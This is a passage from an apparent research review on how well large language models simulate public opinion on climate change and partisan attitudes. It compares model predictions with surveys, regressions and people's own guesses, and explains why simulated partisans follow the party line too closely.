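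A shortage of text may partly explain why the models underestimated belief in global warming among Black Americans, but the covariates probably contributed. When the profiles contained only demographic facts, the models predicted that nearly everyone would say global warming is happening, so they can hardly have underestimated belief then. The underestimate must have appeared once the profiles included covariates. If many Black Americans believe that global warming is happening but seldom discuss it or haven't heard that scientists agree, a model that relies too much on those two facts will wrongly predict that some of them are doubters.

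Lee and colleagues could test this by removing one covariate at a time and checking whether the underestimate shrinks. They could also compare Black and white respondents who gave the same answers to all three covariate questions. If the model is wrong only about the Black respondents, the likely problem is what it has learned about them as a group. If it underestimates belief among everyone who rarely discusses global warming, the problem is the weight it gives to discussion.

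Mistakes like these could have consequences outside research. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) notes that at least seven federal agencies were using AI tools in 2024 to analyse public comments on environmental regulations.

### What a regression would achieve with the same profile

A logistic regression is the obvious comparison. It estimates the probability that a person says yes from a weighted sum of the facts in their profile:

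log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b₁ × (age) + b₂ × (party) + … + c₁ × (importance) + c₂ × (discussion) + c₃ × (consensus)

A researcher would choose the weights using half of the survey's respondents and then predict the other half's answers. The regression has a large advantage over a language model because it is fitted to real answers to the question it predicts.

With demographic facts alone, the fitted model might also give nearly everyone a probability above one half. If the researcher counted each of those people as a yes, the topline would be as wrong as the language models' was. But fitting sets the constant a so that the average probability matches the share of people who said yes in the half of the sample used for fitting. Averaging the probabilities should therefore give a topline very close to 73%, even if the profile doesn't help predict individual answers.

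A regression that included the covariates would probably match or beat GPT-4 at predicting individuals' beliefs too. It would estimate how much each covariate matters, whereas language models tend to exaggerate the effects. In Germany and Taiwan, statistical methods trained on the survey clearly outperformed language models that had the same information about each person. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, also used regressions as a benchmark, but for predicting what people in 125 countries think about others' willingness to pay for climate action.

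Refitting the regression with only the three covariates would be useful. If the new regression did as well as GPT-4 with a full profile, very little of the improvement that Lee and colleagues found would come from the language model.

According to the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, a regression cannot read a new question and estimate how people would answer it. A good example is a question about the Foreign Pollution Fee Act, a bill from Republican senators that would charge a fee on imports based on the pollution caused in making them. In a fall 2025 survey by the center and the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, only 2% of registered voters had heard a lot or a moderate amount about the bill, but 78% supported it after reading a short description.

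Before that survey, there were no answers to fit a regression to, but a language model could have made an estimate. The question would have been hard because the bill has both Republican sponsors and an environmental purpose. A model that relied on only one of these facts could easily have mispredicted one party's answers. A fair comparison would measure how many real answers a regression needs to become more accurate than the language model. If it needs a few hundred, the language model is mainly useful for choosing survey questions.

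### Tests with newer models

In *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, Li and Ji (2026) ran a much larger test, with 59,508 people in 62 countries. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku demographic and socioeconomic facts about each person. The models predicted how strongly the person believed in climate change and supported climate policies, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and how much the person would do in a task that measured environmental action.

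| | Belief | Policy support | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error across countries, by model | 0.2 to 0.7 points | −0.6 to 8.6 points | −12.8 to 13.6 points |
| Average size of the error for an individual | 16 to 18 points | 16 to 18 points | 40 to 43 points |

These results don't show the universal belief that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced. The scale may be part of the reason, because a model can answer 70 for a person it rates as fairly likely to accept climate science, instead of having to choose between yes and no. The result is also evidence that models' own views on climate science don't always bias their answers.

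The very small error for belief is partly an effect of averaging, because countries where a model was too high cancel out those where it was too low. Li and Ji found a correlation of only 0.29 to 0.39 between the models' ranking of the countries and the real ranking. A model could also have overstated belief in the United States without much effect on an average of 62 countries. For every model and every outcome, the simulated answers varied less than real ones, so wider answer scales alone don't restore the real range of opinion.

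Li and Ji also fitted regressions, and the language models predicted individuals' answers almost as well, even though they were given no examples of real answers. They did better than the German and Taiwanese studies would suggest. One possible reason is that demographics only weakly predict climate attitudes, so a regression gains less from being fitted to real answers.

The models did much worse at predicting how people's views would change. The participants had been in experiments testing 11 ways of influencing climate attitudes, such as telling people that scientists agree or having them imagine their future selves. The models' estimates of the effects were off by about 9 points on average, compared with about 4 for the regressions. A model's accuracy in predicting a country's existing attitudes was only weakly related to its accuracy in predicting the effects there.

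GPT-4o-mini overestimated the effect on belief by about 8 points for messages that rely on reasoning, such as the one about scientific agreement. When Li and Ji rewrote that message to remove its persuasive force, the overestimate shrank by about 4.5 points. The model apparently responded to how convincing the text sounded, while real people's beliefs changed much less than it predicted. A campaign that used simulated respondents to choose its climate messages could therefore expect far larger changes in belief than it would get, even if the simulation initially matched public opinion well.

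## Guessing what other people think about climate: models against people and simple statistics

A model that answers as a Republican is in effect guessing what Republicans think. People make the same kind of guess about each other, so we can compare the models' accuracy with theirs. Researchers call a person's own view a first-order belief and their belief about other people's views a second-order belief. For example, someone may support a carbon tax but think that most Americans oppose it. People guess others' climate views so poorly that a model can be more accurate than they are and still be less accurate than a very simple calculation.

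### How far off people are

Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 Americans what percentage of the country held certain views. They compared the average guesses with the results of Yale's surveys from the same year, which described the policies in the same words.

| | Actual share | Average guess |
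|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Support a carbon tax, with other taxes cut to match | 67% | 37% |
| Support solar and wind power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support 100% renewable electricity by 2035 | 66% | 40% |
| Support a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Depending on the question, between 79% and 88% of people guessed too low. Republicans guessed 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats, but both groups put support below half. Education hardly helped, since people with a doctorate were off by 27 points and people with 12 years of school but no diploma by 28.

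People in other countries also underestimate public support for climate action. Our World in Data reports that 69% of people surveyed in 125 countries said they would give 1% of their income to tackle climate change, while the average guess was 43%. Policymakers guessed 37%, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford social scientists find policymakers underestimate public support for climate action*. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) found smaller errors for belief in human-caused climate change. People in 11 countries underestimated how common this belief was by between 7.5 points (Indonesia) and 20.8 points (Brazil).

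### Why people guess too low

Psychologists call a shared mistake of this kind pluralistic ignorance. One possible cause is false consensus, the tendency to assume that other people agree with you. It explains why Republicans give lower estimates of public support for climate policy than Democrats do. It also predicts that people who support climate policy will overestimate public support, but they underestimate it too.

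Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?*, tested whether people's social circles could be responsible. In their model, people estimate support by looking at those they are connected to. Suppose that two-thirds of the public support a policy, and that a supporter is r times as likely to know any given supporter as any given opponent. The share of support that this person sees is then

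2r / (2r + 1)

If r is 1, supporters see the true share of two-thirds. For them to see only 40%, r would have to be one third, making supporters three times as likely to know any given opponent as any given fellow supporter. Landgren and colleagues consider this unrealistic. News coverage that gives opponents too much space could also produce the pattern, but they found mixed evidence that coverage as a whole does so.

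Uncertainty may also explain why people misjudge what others think. A person who isn't sure of a percentage may mix what they have seen with a middling figure, and so underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones. Kevin Tiede and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,081 people in Germany and the United States, which they first described in *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*, reports that 37% of participants in one experiment said they would donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4% did so when they got the chance. The average guess was 34% for the first share and 23% for the second. The University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published* describes this as a general habit of moving extreme values "towards the centre".

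A pull toward 50% can't fully explain the American guesses, because it would never turn a true share of 67% into a guess of 37%. The guesses would have to be pulled toward a lower number. Tiede's two pairs of figures are consistent with this, since a straight line through them leaves a true share of about 33% unchanged and turns 67% into 44%, but two points are very little evidence. Sparkman and colleagues also suggest that people may be remembering a time when climate policies had less support, which would give them a low starting point.

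### A chatbot against partisans' guesses

Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, compared people's guesses about the other party with a chatbot's answers. In the relevant one of their five experiments, 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans recruited online rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including "I would describe myself as environmentally responsible". They then estimated how a typical member of the other party would rate the same statements.

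The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its prompt described an American consumer who identified as a Democrat or a Republican, but did not specify age, race or ideology. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it, rather than using only the most likely rating.

| | Party's own answers | Other party's average guess | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
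| Republicans | 3.73 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 3.96 | 4.58 |

The average Republican agreed with these statements, but Democrats thought the average Republican disagreed. Democrats' average guess was about one and a half standard deviations too low (d = 1.49). The chatbot also underestimated Republicans' agreement, but by 0.64 points, compared with 1.57 for Democrats.

Republicans' average guess about Democrats was off by 0.19 points, while the chatbot's guess was off by 0.43. But averaging understates how wrong individuals are, because guesses that are too high cancel out guesses that are too low. Individual Republicans were off by 0.70 points on average and individual Democrats by 1.68, so the chatbot was closer to the truth than the average individual in either party.

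Participants then talked with the chatbot for ten minutes about environmental policy and guessed again. Democrats' average error fell from 1.68 to 1.05 and Republicans' from 0.70 to 0.54. This experiment had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question a second time.

The six statements are about shopping and personal habits rather than climate change, so a model could do well on them and badly on climate policy. The predictions about Republicans were compared with what these 252 volunteers said about themselves, and some may have described themselves as greener than they are. Lira Luttges and colleagues measured the chatbot's position with only one model from 2024 and one short prompt per party.

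### Reproducing people's mistakes

A chatbot that represents Republicans should describe them accurately, but a simulation of what people believe about others needs to reproduce the mistakes people make.

Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, tested how well models predict partisans' views of each other, though not on climate. Real partisans expect the other party to judge them more harshly than it does. Meta's Llama 3.1, when given simple profiles, showed the reverse for both parties. GPT-4o showed the reverse for Democrats even when given a detailed life story. When long invented interviews replaced the simple profiles, Llama 3.1 got the direction right, but the difference between expected and actual judgments was still too small.

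The largest test on climate is Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*. An earlier version's title stated that models predict these perceptions "accurately". The final version, which appeared in October, has a question as its title and mostly concludes that models cannot predict them.

The test uses the 125-country survey mentioned above, which had 129,902 respondents. Each person said whether they would contribute 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and then guessed what percentage of others in their country would. The models had to predict the average guess in each country. Across countries, these averages had a mean of 41.3%, while about 70% of people said they would contribute.

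Willingness varies more between countries than people's guesses about it do. In Guinea, 83.6% of people were willing, compared with 51.1% in France, but the average guess was 39.7% in Guinea and 38.1% in France. A model therefore had to predict fairly small differences between countries' average guesses.

Powdthavee and Geiger tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These were small or inexpensive models when the main study ran in late 2025, and all are well behind current ones. The system prompt told the models to reason from the information provided and not to rely on survey results they remembered.

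Each model made predictions at eight levels of information:

1. the country's name only
2. the name plus average age, education and religiosity
3. the name plus economic facts, such as income per person and inequality
4. the name plus average temperature
5. the name plus the measured share of people willing to pay
6. the social and economic facts together
7. the social and economic facts plus temperature
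8. everything

| | Average error, name only | Correlation, name only | Average error, everything | Correlation, everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.56 points | −0.11 | 5.06 points | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.12 points | 0.10 | 6.83 points | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.99 points | −0.12 | 13.60 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 points | 0.04 | 14.92 points | 0.70 |

Claude's error of 5.06 points is only slightly lower than the 5.44 points from guessing the world average of 41.3% for every country. A regression that uses only the measured willingness has a lower error, 4.03 points.

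Both of these rules had an advantage because they used the survey answers that the models were trying to predict. Someone who didn't know the world average and guessed 50% everywhere would have been off by at least 8.7 points, so Claude had some idea of the general level even from country names. But regressions that Powdthavee and Geiger fitted to 80% of the countries and tested on the rest also did better than the models. Their average error was 3.90 points, compared with 4.48 for Claude on the 113 countries with complete data. The regressions' lead over Claude could be due to chance, but their lead over the other three models was too large for that.

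### How a model can have a low error and know little about each country

The link between error and correlation is easiest to see with squared errors. Let s₁ be the standard deviation of the predictions across countries, s₂ the standard deviation of the real figures, and r the correlation between them. Then

average squared error = (difference between the two averages)² + s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂

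If r is zero, the last term disappears and any variation in the predictions only adds to the error. A model that can't distinguish between countries therefore scores best by predicting the same number for all of them, as long as that number is about right.

Claude's predictions varied less than the real figures. Even when Claude was given all the information, its predictions had a standard deviation of 3.9 points, about half the real 7.4. They ranged from 28.5% to 47.6%, while the real figures ranged from 19.4% to 64.7%.

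GPT-4o mini and Gemini ranked the countries better than Claude did, but they gave willingness too much weight, and the overall level of their estimates was far off. A high correlation is easy to get here. Using each country's willingness figure as the prediction would give a correlation of about 0.73, higher than any of the four models achieved, with an error of 28.7 points.

### What the models needed to be told

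Only the two levels that included measured willingness produced a clear correlation with the real figures. At the other six, correlations stayed near zero, no matter how many facts about age, income or temperature the prompt contained. This resembles the American climate surveys, where models needed issue covariates, but differs from Wang's finding for European opinion, where adding the country's name made a clear difference.

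Powdthavee and Geiger also started from the full prompt and removed one kind of information at a time. Without willingness, the correlations fell to between −0.10 and 0.15. Removing anything else hardly mattered. For Claude and Llama, the drop in correlation was hard to see from the average error, which rose only modestly because their predictions drifted back toward the world average.

The researchers then put false information into the prompts. When they swapped high and low willingness figures, Llama's correlation with the real answers fell from 0.51 to 0.06 and Claude's from 0.47 to 0.24. Attaching a poor country's name to a rich country's facts, or the reverse, changed the average error by less than a point, so the models were mostly converting one number in the prompt into their estimate.

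This is a serious practical problem, because a researcher who has measured willingness has already run a survey and could have asked the second question too. Powdthavee and Geiger therefore tested whether a model could supply the willingness figure itself. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic had retired Claude 3.5 Haiku by then. Its estimates of willingness were off by 34.7 points on average and correlated at −0.05 with the real figures. Most of the estimates must have been too low, because the true average was about 70% and no estimate could exceed 100%.

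The same model's error in predicting people's guesses was 8.5 points when it had the real figures and 17.4 points when it used its own estimates. The correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.08.

### Whether the models had memorised the survey

The survey's results came out in February 2024, so some of the models could have been trained on them. Powdthavee and Geiger looked for signs of this in three ways.

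Powdthavee and Geiger named the survey and asked the models to recall each country's figure. Claude Haiku 4.5, whose training data go up to July 2025, was off by 8.0 points. They compare this with Claude 3.5 Haiku's error of 5.06 points with full information. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Haiku 4.5 was itself off by 8.3 points with full information. Still, Haiku 4.5 would not have done worse than a constant guess if it had remembered the figures.

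They also compared versions of the same model family from before and after publication. Claude 3 Haiku, whose training data ends in August 2023, had an error of 7.3 points, slightly lower than Haiku 4.5's. The older Llama 3.3 had an error of 5.2 points, compared with 6.8 for Llama 4 Maverick. They then compared the four main models' errors with their training cutoffs. Gemini had the latest cutoff and the largest error, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

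Together, these checks make memorisation an unlikely explanation for the results. The design of the survey's website may have made memorisation less likely, since the site shows figures for individual countries only when a visitor points at a map or runs a query.

Newer models weren't consistently more accurate than older ones from the same family, so model progress alone may not make the estimates accurate. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model asked to estimate willingness, and its instructions discouraged it from using survey results from its training data. A more capable model, or one free to use those results, might do considerably better.

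### Guesses about 24 American climate policies

Powdthavee and Geiger also had the models predict Americans' guesses about public support for 24 climate policies, including a carbon tax and the Green New Deal. Llama's average error was 3.7 points, Claude's was 8.3 and GPT-4o mini's was 17.0. Gemini gave no predictions, apparently because a filter blocked questions about policy.

Americans give similar guesses for very different policies, so Llama's result may be less impressive than it looks. Some of the 24 items came from the survey by Sparkman and colleagues. For the five questions in the table near the start of this section, guessing 40% every time would be off by about 2.5 points on average, based on the unrounded figures. Llama's 3.7-point error would be easier to interpret with the same calculation for all 24 policies.

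### What it is worth to beat a partisan's guess

GPT-4o's estimates of Republicans' views on climate were much less distorted than Democrats' estimates. That makes them useful for correcting people's beliefs, because they only need to be more accurate than the beliefs they replace.

Beating Democrats' guesses about Republicans is weak evidence that GPT-4o could replace Republicans in a survey, because those guesses are so easy to beat. Assuming that the parties don't differ would have been at least as accurate as using GPT-4o. A Democrat who used the Democratic average of 4.15 as a guess for Republicans would have been off by 0.42 points, compared with GPT-4o's 0.64. A Republican who used the Republican average as a guess for Democrats would also have been off by 0.42, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.43. GPT-4o put the parties 1.49 points apart, when the real gap was 0.42.

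Models also don't always beat people. Respondents to the survey of 125 countries and Claude Haiku 4.5 both estimated how many people in a country were willing to pay. The average guess of a country's own people was 28.7 points too low, while the model's estimate was off by 34.7 points. People's guesses were also higher in countries where more people were willing, with a correlation of 0.73, but the model's were not. A guess of the true world average for every country would have been off by at most 12.5 points.

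## Why simulated partisans follow the party line too closely

GPT-4o put the parties more than three times as far apart on environmental habits as they really were. This is an example of party-line overfitting, in which simulated partisans hold their party's dominant position more often than real partisans do. It differs from statistical overfitting, in which a model fits accidental features of its training data and then predicts new data badly.

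Party-line overfitting has three signs: the simulated gap between parties is too wide, simulated supporters of the same party differ too little, and their answers on unrelated issues are too strongly correlated. On a yes-or-no question, the first two usually occur together. If 70% of Republicans oppose a climate rule but a simulation puts the figure at 95%, the simulated Republicans are further from Democrats, and only 5% of them dissent from their party's majority instead of 30%.

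A simulation can misstate the gap between the parties' average answers while getting the spread within each party right, or the reverse. Suppose Democrats average 5 and Republicans average 3 on a seven-point scale. A simulation that moves every Democrat up a point and every Republican down a point doubles the gap but leaves the spread within each party unchanged. One that gives every Democrat a 5 and every Republican a 3 gets the gap right but removes the spread.

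A simulation can match the share of Republicans who hold each position and still overstate how many hold both. If 70% of Republicans oppose a climate rule, 70% support a tax cut, and the two opinions are unrelated within the party, then 49% hold both positions (0.7 × 0.7). If the same 30% of simulated Republicans dissent on both issues, 70% hold both, an error that checking each question separately would miss.

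### A diagnosis on three surveys

Bang, Kim and Min (2026) measured all three signs in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave models the age, gender, race, education, party identification and ideology of real Americans and compared the simulated answers with the real ones.

Bang and colleagues simulated people from three surveys. The first, from a study published in 2018, asked 622 people 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The second was the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, with 856 people and 12 questions on subjects such as redistribution, guns and abortion. In the third, 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas. The researchers split each survey in half at random and simulated the people in one half. The difference between the real answers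 in the two halves shows how much of an error could be due to chance.

In the table, 1 means that the simulated people matched the real ones.

| Model and survey | Correlation between unrelated issues | Party gap | Within-party spread | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, survey with climate questions | 1.73 | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 2024 General Social Survey | 2.36 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
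| Qwen3.8-27B, federal spending | 1.58 | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma-4-26B, survey with climate questions | 2.80 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma-4-26B, 2024 General Social Survey | 3.23 | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
| Gemma-4-26B, federal spending | 2.04 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, survey with climate questions | 4.65 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |
| Two halves of the real sample | 0.98–1.08 | 0.98–1.09 | 1.00–1.04 | 1.01–1.20 |

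All three signs appeared in every test. The figures in the last column are so large because they combine the gap and the spread. With two parties of equal size, a party gap of d and a within-party standard deviation of s, the share of the variance in answers that party explains is

R² = d² / (d² + 4s²)

If party explains 10% of the variance among real people, multiplying d by 2.23 and s by 0.41 raises its share to 77%, a 7.7-fold increase that is close to the 7.56-fold increase for GPT-6.1-Sol. The real share can't have been much above 10%, because 7.56 times anything over 13% would be more than 100%. So party probably explained about three-quarters of the variance in GPT-6.1-Sol's answers to these questions, but it explained very little of the variance in real people's answers.

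Party matters more than that for beliefs about global warming. In the Pew survey, where 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans blamed human activity, party explains about 29% of the variance in answers if the two groups are equally large. A simulation could multiply that share by at most about 3.4, which would bring it to 100%. The ratios in the table are averages over all the questions in a survey, so the exaggeration may have been smaller on the climate questions alone.

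When a model relies too much on party, its simulated opinions on unrelated issues also become too strongly correlated. If party is the only link between two opinions, their correlation is the square root of the product of the shares of variance that party explains in each. The correlation is therefore 0.10 when party explains 10% of the variance in both opinions, and 0.77 when it explains 77%.

But party isn't the only thing that links Gemma's answers on different issues. When Bang and colleagues adjusted Gemma's answers to the survey with climate questions so that each party's percentages were right, its answers on unrelated issues were still about twice as correlated as real people's. Ideology is a likely reason, because the profiles also included it and it could make conservative Republicans differ from moderate ones in the same way on every issue.

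GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme model on all four measures, but the comparison wasn't quite even. Bang and colleagues tested it on only one survey and had it answer all 14 questions at once, which may have encouraged consistent answers. They also took a single answer from it for each question, whereas they drew Qwen's and Gemma's answers at random from the models' probabilities.

Random draws make simulated people look more varied than they are. Qwen's within-party spread on the survey with climate questions was 0.91 times that of real people. But after the adjustment for party percentages, the correlation between a simulated person's first and second answers to the same question was only about half that for real people asked ten days apart, so much of Qwen's spread came from simulated people answering inconsistently. Bang and colleagues propose a correction that gives each simulated person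 lasting views of their own.

### Most people do not hold a party package

Political scientists have long known that ordinary people's opinions are only loosely connected. In the classic account, *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) used "constraint" to mean how well one could predict a person's other opinions after learning one of them. For example, one might expect someone who opposes expanding Social Security to oppose steeply progressive income taxes too.

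Few of these connections are logical. Converse argued that a very small number of people combine opinions into packages, and that everyone else learns from them "what goes with what". People who pay little attention to politics never receive most of this information, so their opinions on different issues are only weakly related.

Converse used interviews from the 1950s, in which Americans said in their own words what they liked and disliked about the parties and candidates. Only 2.5% judged politics by an abstract standard such as liberal against conservative, and another 9% mentioned one without relying on it much or clearly understanding it. The largest group, 42%, thought about which party would help groups such as farmers or working people. A further 24% mostly credited or blamed a party for good or bad times, and 22.5% said nothing about policy.

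Bang and colleagues write that, in Converse's terms, the simulated public answers "like a population of ideologues". Real partisans don't always follow the party line. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man, yet he felt strongly that private business should handle electric power and housing. A language model told that someone is a strong Socialist would probably never give that answer.

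These interviews are about seventy years old, and American voters may have become more consistent since then. But on questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, the simulated opinions were still 2.4 to 3.2 times as correlated across unrelated issues as real ones.

Partisans may have moved apart since people answered the survey with climate questions. If so, a model that described today's public correctly would look too partisan compared with their answers. That could explain some of the error, since Qwen and Gemma both exaggerated the party gap less on the 2024 survey. It can't easily explain why both models exaggerated the correlations between unrelated issues more on that survey. However, the two surveys covered different subjects, and the 2024 survey had no climate questions. The evidence that current models exaggerate partisan differences in general is therefore stronger than the evidence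 of how much they do so on climate today.

Political scientists disagree about voters who look moderate overall. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) summarises the dispute. Some researchers conclude that most of these voters have centrist opinions on each issue, and others that they combine strongly liberal opinions with strongly conservative ones. In either case, a simulation that makes everyone adopt all of their party's positions would be wrong about these voters.

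### Errors by party on 30 policy questions

The test by Shor and colleagues covers more models and more questions. Five of its 30 questions concern climate, energy or the environment: regulating carbon dioxide, requiring renewable electricity, raising fuel efficiency, enforcing clean air and water laws, and a carbon tariff. The paper is an unfinished draft from January 2026, so its numbers could still change. Several sections have only a heading, many citations are blank, and the abstract mentions 18 models while the tables list about 30.

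For predictions about individuals, PRE averaged 0.31 among commercial cloud models and 0.22 among small models that run on a personal computer. The full range was 0.07 to 0.35. GPT-5 mini scored 0.31, barely higher than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0.29. A model could reach a PRE of about 0.3 using party alone, since the party-only simulation in the earlier worked example scored 0.40.

To see more directly what the models relied on, Shor and colleagues fitted one regression to the real answers and another to the simulated answers, using the same facts about each person, and compared the weights. They report that the models relied heavily on party on every issue, and they found much less evidence that the models used other characteristics accurately.

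The next table shows the median error in the estimated percentage supporting a policy, in points, for five of the models.

| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.5 | 9.6 | 10.5 | 27.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |

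Every model in the draft had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. Gemini 3 Flash was typically off by 20 points for Democrats and 33 for Republicans, yet its toplines were among the most accurate. Errors that large can produce an accurate topline only if they largely cancel, as they would if the simulation moved the two parties in opposite directions.

The larger errors for Republicans could reflect a general liberal bias in the models, but they could also arise without one if the models exaggerate how closely partisans follow the party line. When a simulation makes everyone follow the party line, its error for each party is the share of supporters who disagree with that line, so the difference between the parties' errors depends on which questions a survey asks. In the April climate survey, nearly all Democrats and most Republicans supported regulating carbon dioxide.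 A simulation with every Democrat in favor and every Republican against would be off by less than 10 points for Democrats and by more than 50 for Republicans. On whether humans are causing most of the warming, a simulation that split the parties the same way would be off by 25 points for Democrats and 21 for Republicans.

Shor and colleagues also combined each person's answers to all 30 questions into a single position on a left-right scale. Claude 3 Haiku, which predicted individual answers best, ranked second to last of 27 models at predicting this position. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters ranked first, although its PRE was only 0.26. This pattern would be expected if giving the party's majority answer often matches a person's answer to a single question, but doing so on all 30 questions places the person too far to the left or right.

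The draft includes a column labelled polarization but doesn't define it. If the column measures how much the models exaggerated the distance between the parties on this scale, 26 of the 27 models exaggerated it, and the larger models generally did so more than the small ones. Bang and colleagues also found no sign that larger models had less of this problem.

### Early evidence from feelings about the parties

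Researchers first saw these errors in simulations of how people feel about each other. In 2023, political scientists gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles of 7,530 participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. The model answered as each person 30 times, rating parties, racial and religious groups, and others from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

The simulated averages for the whole sample were fairly close to the real ones, but within each party, simulated feelings about political groups were too extreme, often by 10 to 20 points. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans' feelings were similarly exaggerated.

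On average, real partisans felt about 55 points warmer toward their own party than toward the other, and simulated partisans felt about 60 points warmer. The standard deviation of this difference was 31.4 points among real people but only 16.1 among simulated ones. Because the simulated answers vary less, someone using them to plan a survey would recruit too few people. The simulated data imply that 33 people would be enough to detect the increase in partisan hostility since 2012 with 99% certainty, but the usual formula gives about 300 when it uses the real difference and spread.

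Regressions on the simulated ratings were also unreliable. About half (48%) of the estimated links between a personal characteristic and a feeling differed significantly from the link in the real data. In about a third of those cases, the simulated link had the wrong sign, so a characteristic associated with warmer feelings among real people could be associated with colder ones in the simulation.

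GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and the same prompts gave noticeably different ratings after OpenAI updated the model that summer, so the exact figures no longer apply. But the pattern of accurate overall averages and exaggerated differences between the parties has appeared again in much newer models. Shor and colleagues complain that later papers mostly cite this work as a success because of its overall averages.

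### Text written by committed partisans

One possible cause is that most writing about politics comes from people who are interested in it. Converse estimated that people who commented on politics in public were a fraction of 1% of the population and mostly talked to each other. Social media lets many more people publish their opinions, but someone with no interest in tax policy still rarely writes about it. Text used to train a model would therefore include many Republicans who hold the full set of Republican positions and few who had never connected the issues.

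Public writing may even express more consistent opinions than its writers hold. Coppock and Green (2022) found that when politicians and party activists change their minds on one issue, their related opinions don't change with it. Their opinions are nevertheless consistent with each other at any given moment, possibly because other people criticise them for inconsistency. The same pressure would affect what people are willing to publish.

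This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The explanation is also incomplete, because GPT-4o-mini described divided groups better than it imitated their members. Its training text must therefore have contained a good deal of information about disagreement within groups.

A test without party labels supports the same conclusion. Aldahoul and colleagues had 43 models answer 46 questions from the Cooperative Election Study as an American voter, without telling them which party the voter supported. The answers were about as inconsistent across issues as those of real voters. The same model could be more liberal than strong Democrats on one subject and more conservative than strong Republicans on another. If models had simply learned from political text that opinions follow party lines, their answers should have been more consistent. However, the answers partly reflect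 how developers train chatbots to respond to political questions, so they are only weak evidence about what models learned from the text.

### Profiles that name the party

The profile in a prompt usually states a person's party in its own sentence, next to age and education, as one of half a dozen facts the model can use. But a real person may hardly think about their party when someone asks them about veterans' care.

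Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tested this by removing political facts from profiles based on the 2020 election study. The full profiles included the person's party, their 2020 vote, and lists of people and groups they loved or hated. The researchers removed the lists first, then the party, and finally the vote, but kept ideology, demographics and the problems the person considered most important. The main results come from GPT-4o mini, and three other models showed the same pattern.

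With full profiles, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party was 15 points wider than in the survey. Removing the lists alone brought the gap down to the survey value. This is unsurprising, because a sentence such as "You hate Donald Trump" almost gives the answer. Also removing party and vote made the gap too narrow.

Naming the party had a clearer effect on what simulated partisans thought of each other. With full profiles, every simulated Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats. Removing the lists didn't change these judgments, which softened only when the party was removed too. The election study has no matching questions, so it is unknown how many real partisans hold these views, but it is hard to believe that all of them do.

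The same happened when the models simulated whom partisans would follow on social media. With party and vote both removed, 46% of simulated Democrats and 22% of simulated Republicans would follow someone from the other party. In a study of American Twitter users in 2012, 33% of liberals followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals. This is only a rough benchmark, because the Twitter users all followed politicians, which makes them more partisan than most people.

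Michailidis and colleagues suggest that simulated partisans follow the party line too closely because of salience. A survey records what people think about a subject but usually not how much they care, and a profile turns each answer into an instruction that always applies. Adding other facts to the profiles didn't reduce the effect. When half of the profiles said "You love soccer" and the other half "You hate soccer", political polarization stayed the same.

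This is the best evidence for any of the three causes, because the researchers changed only the profile. But it concerns feelings and social ties, not beliefs about policy or climate. It also shows why leaving party out isn't a simple solution, because it removes real differences along with exaggerated ones.

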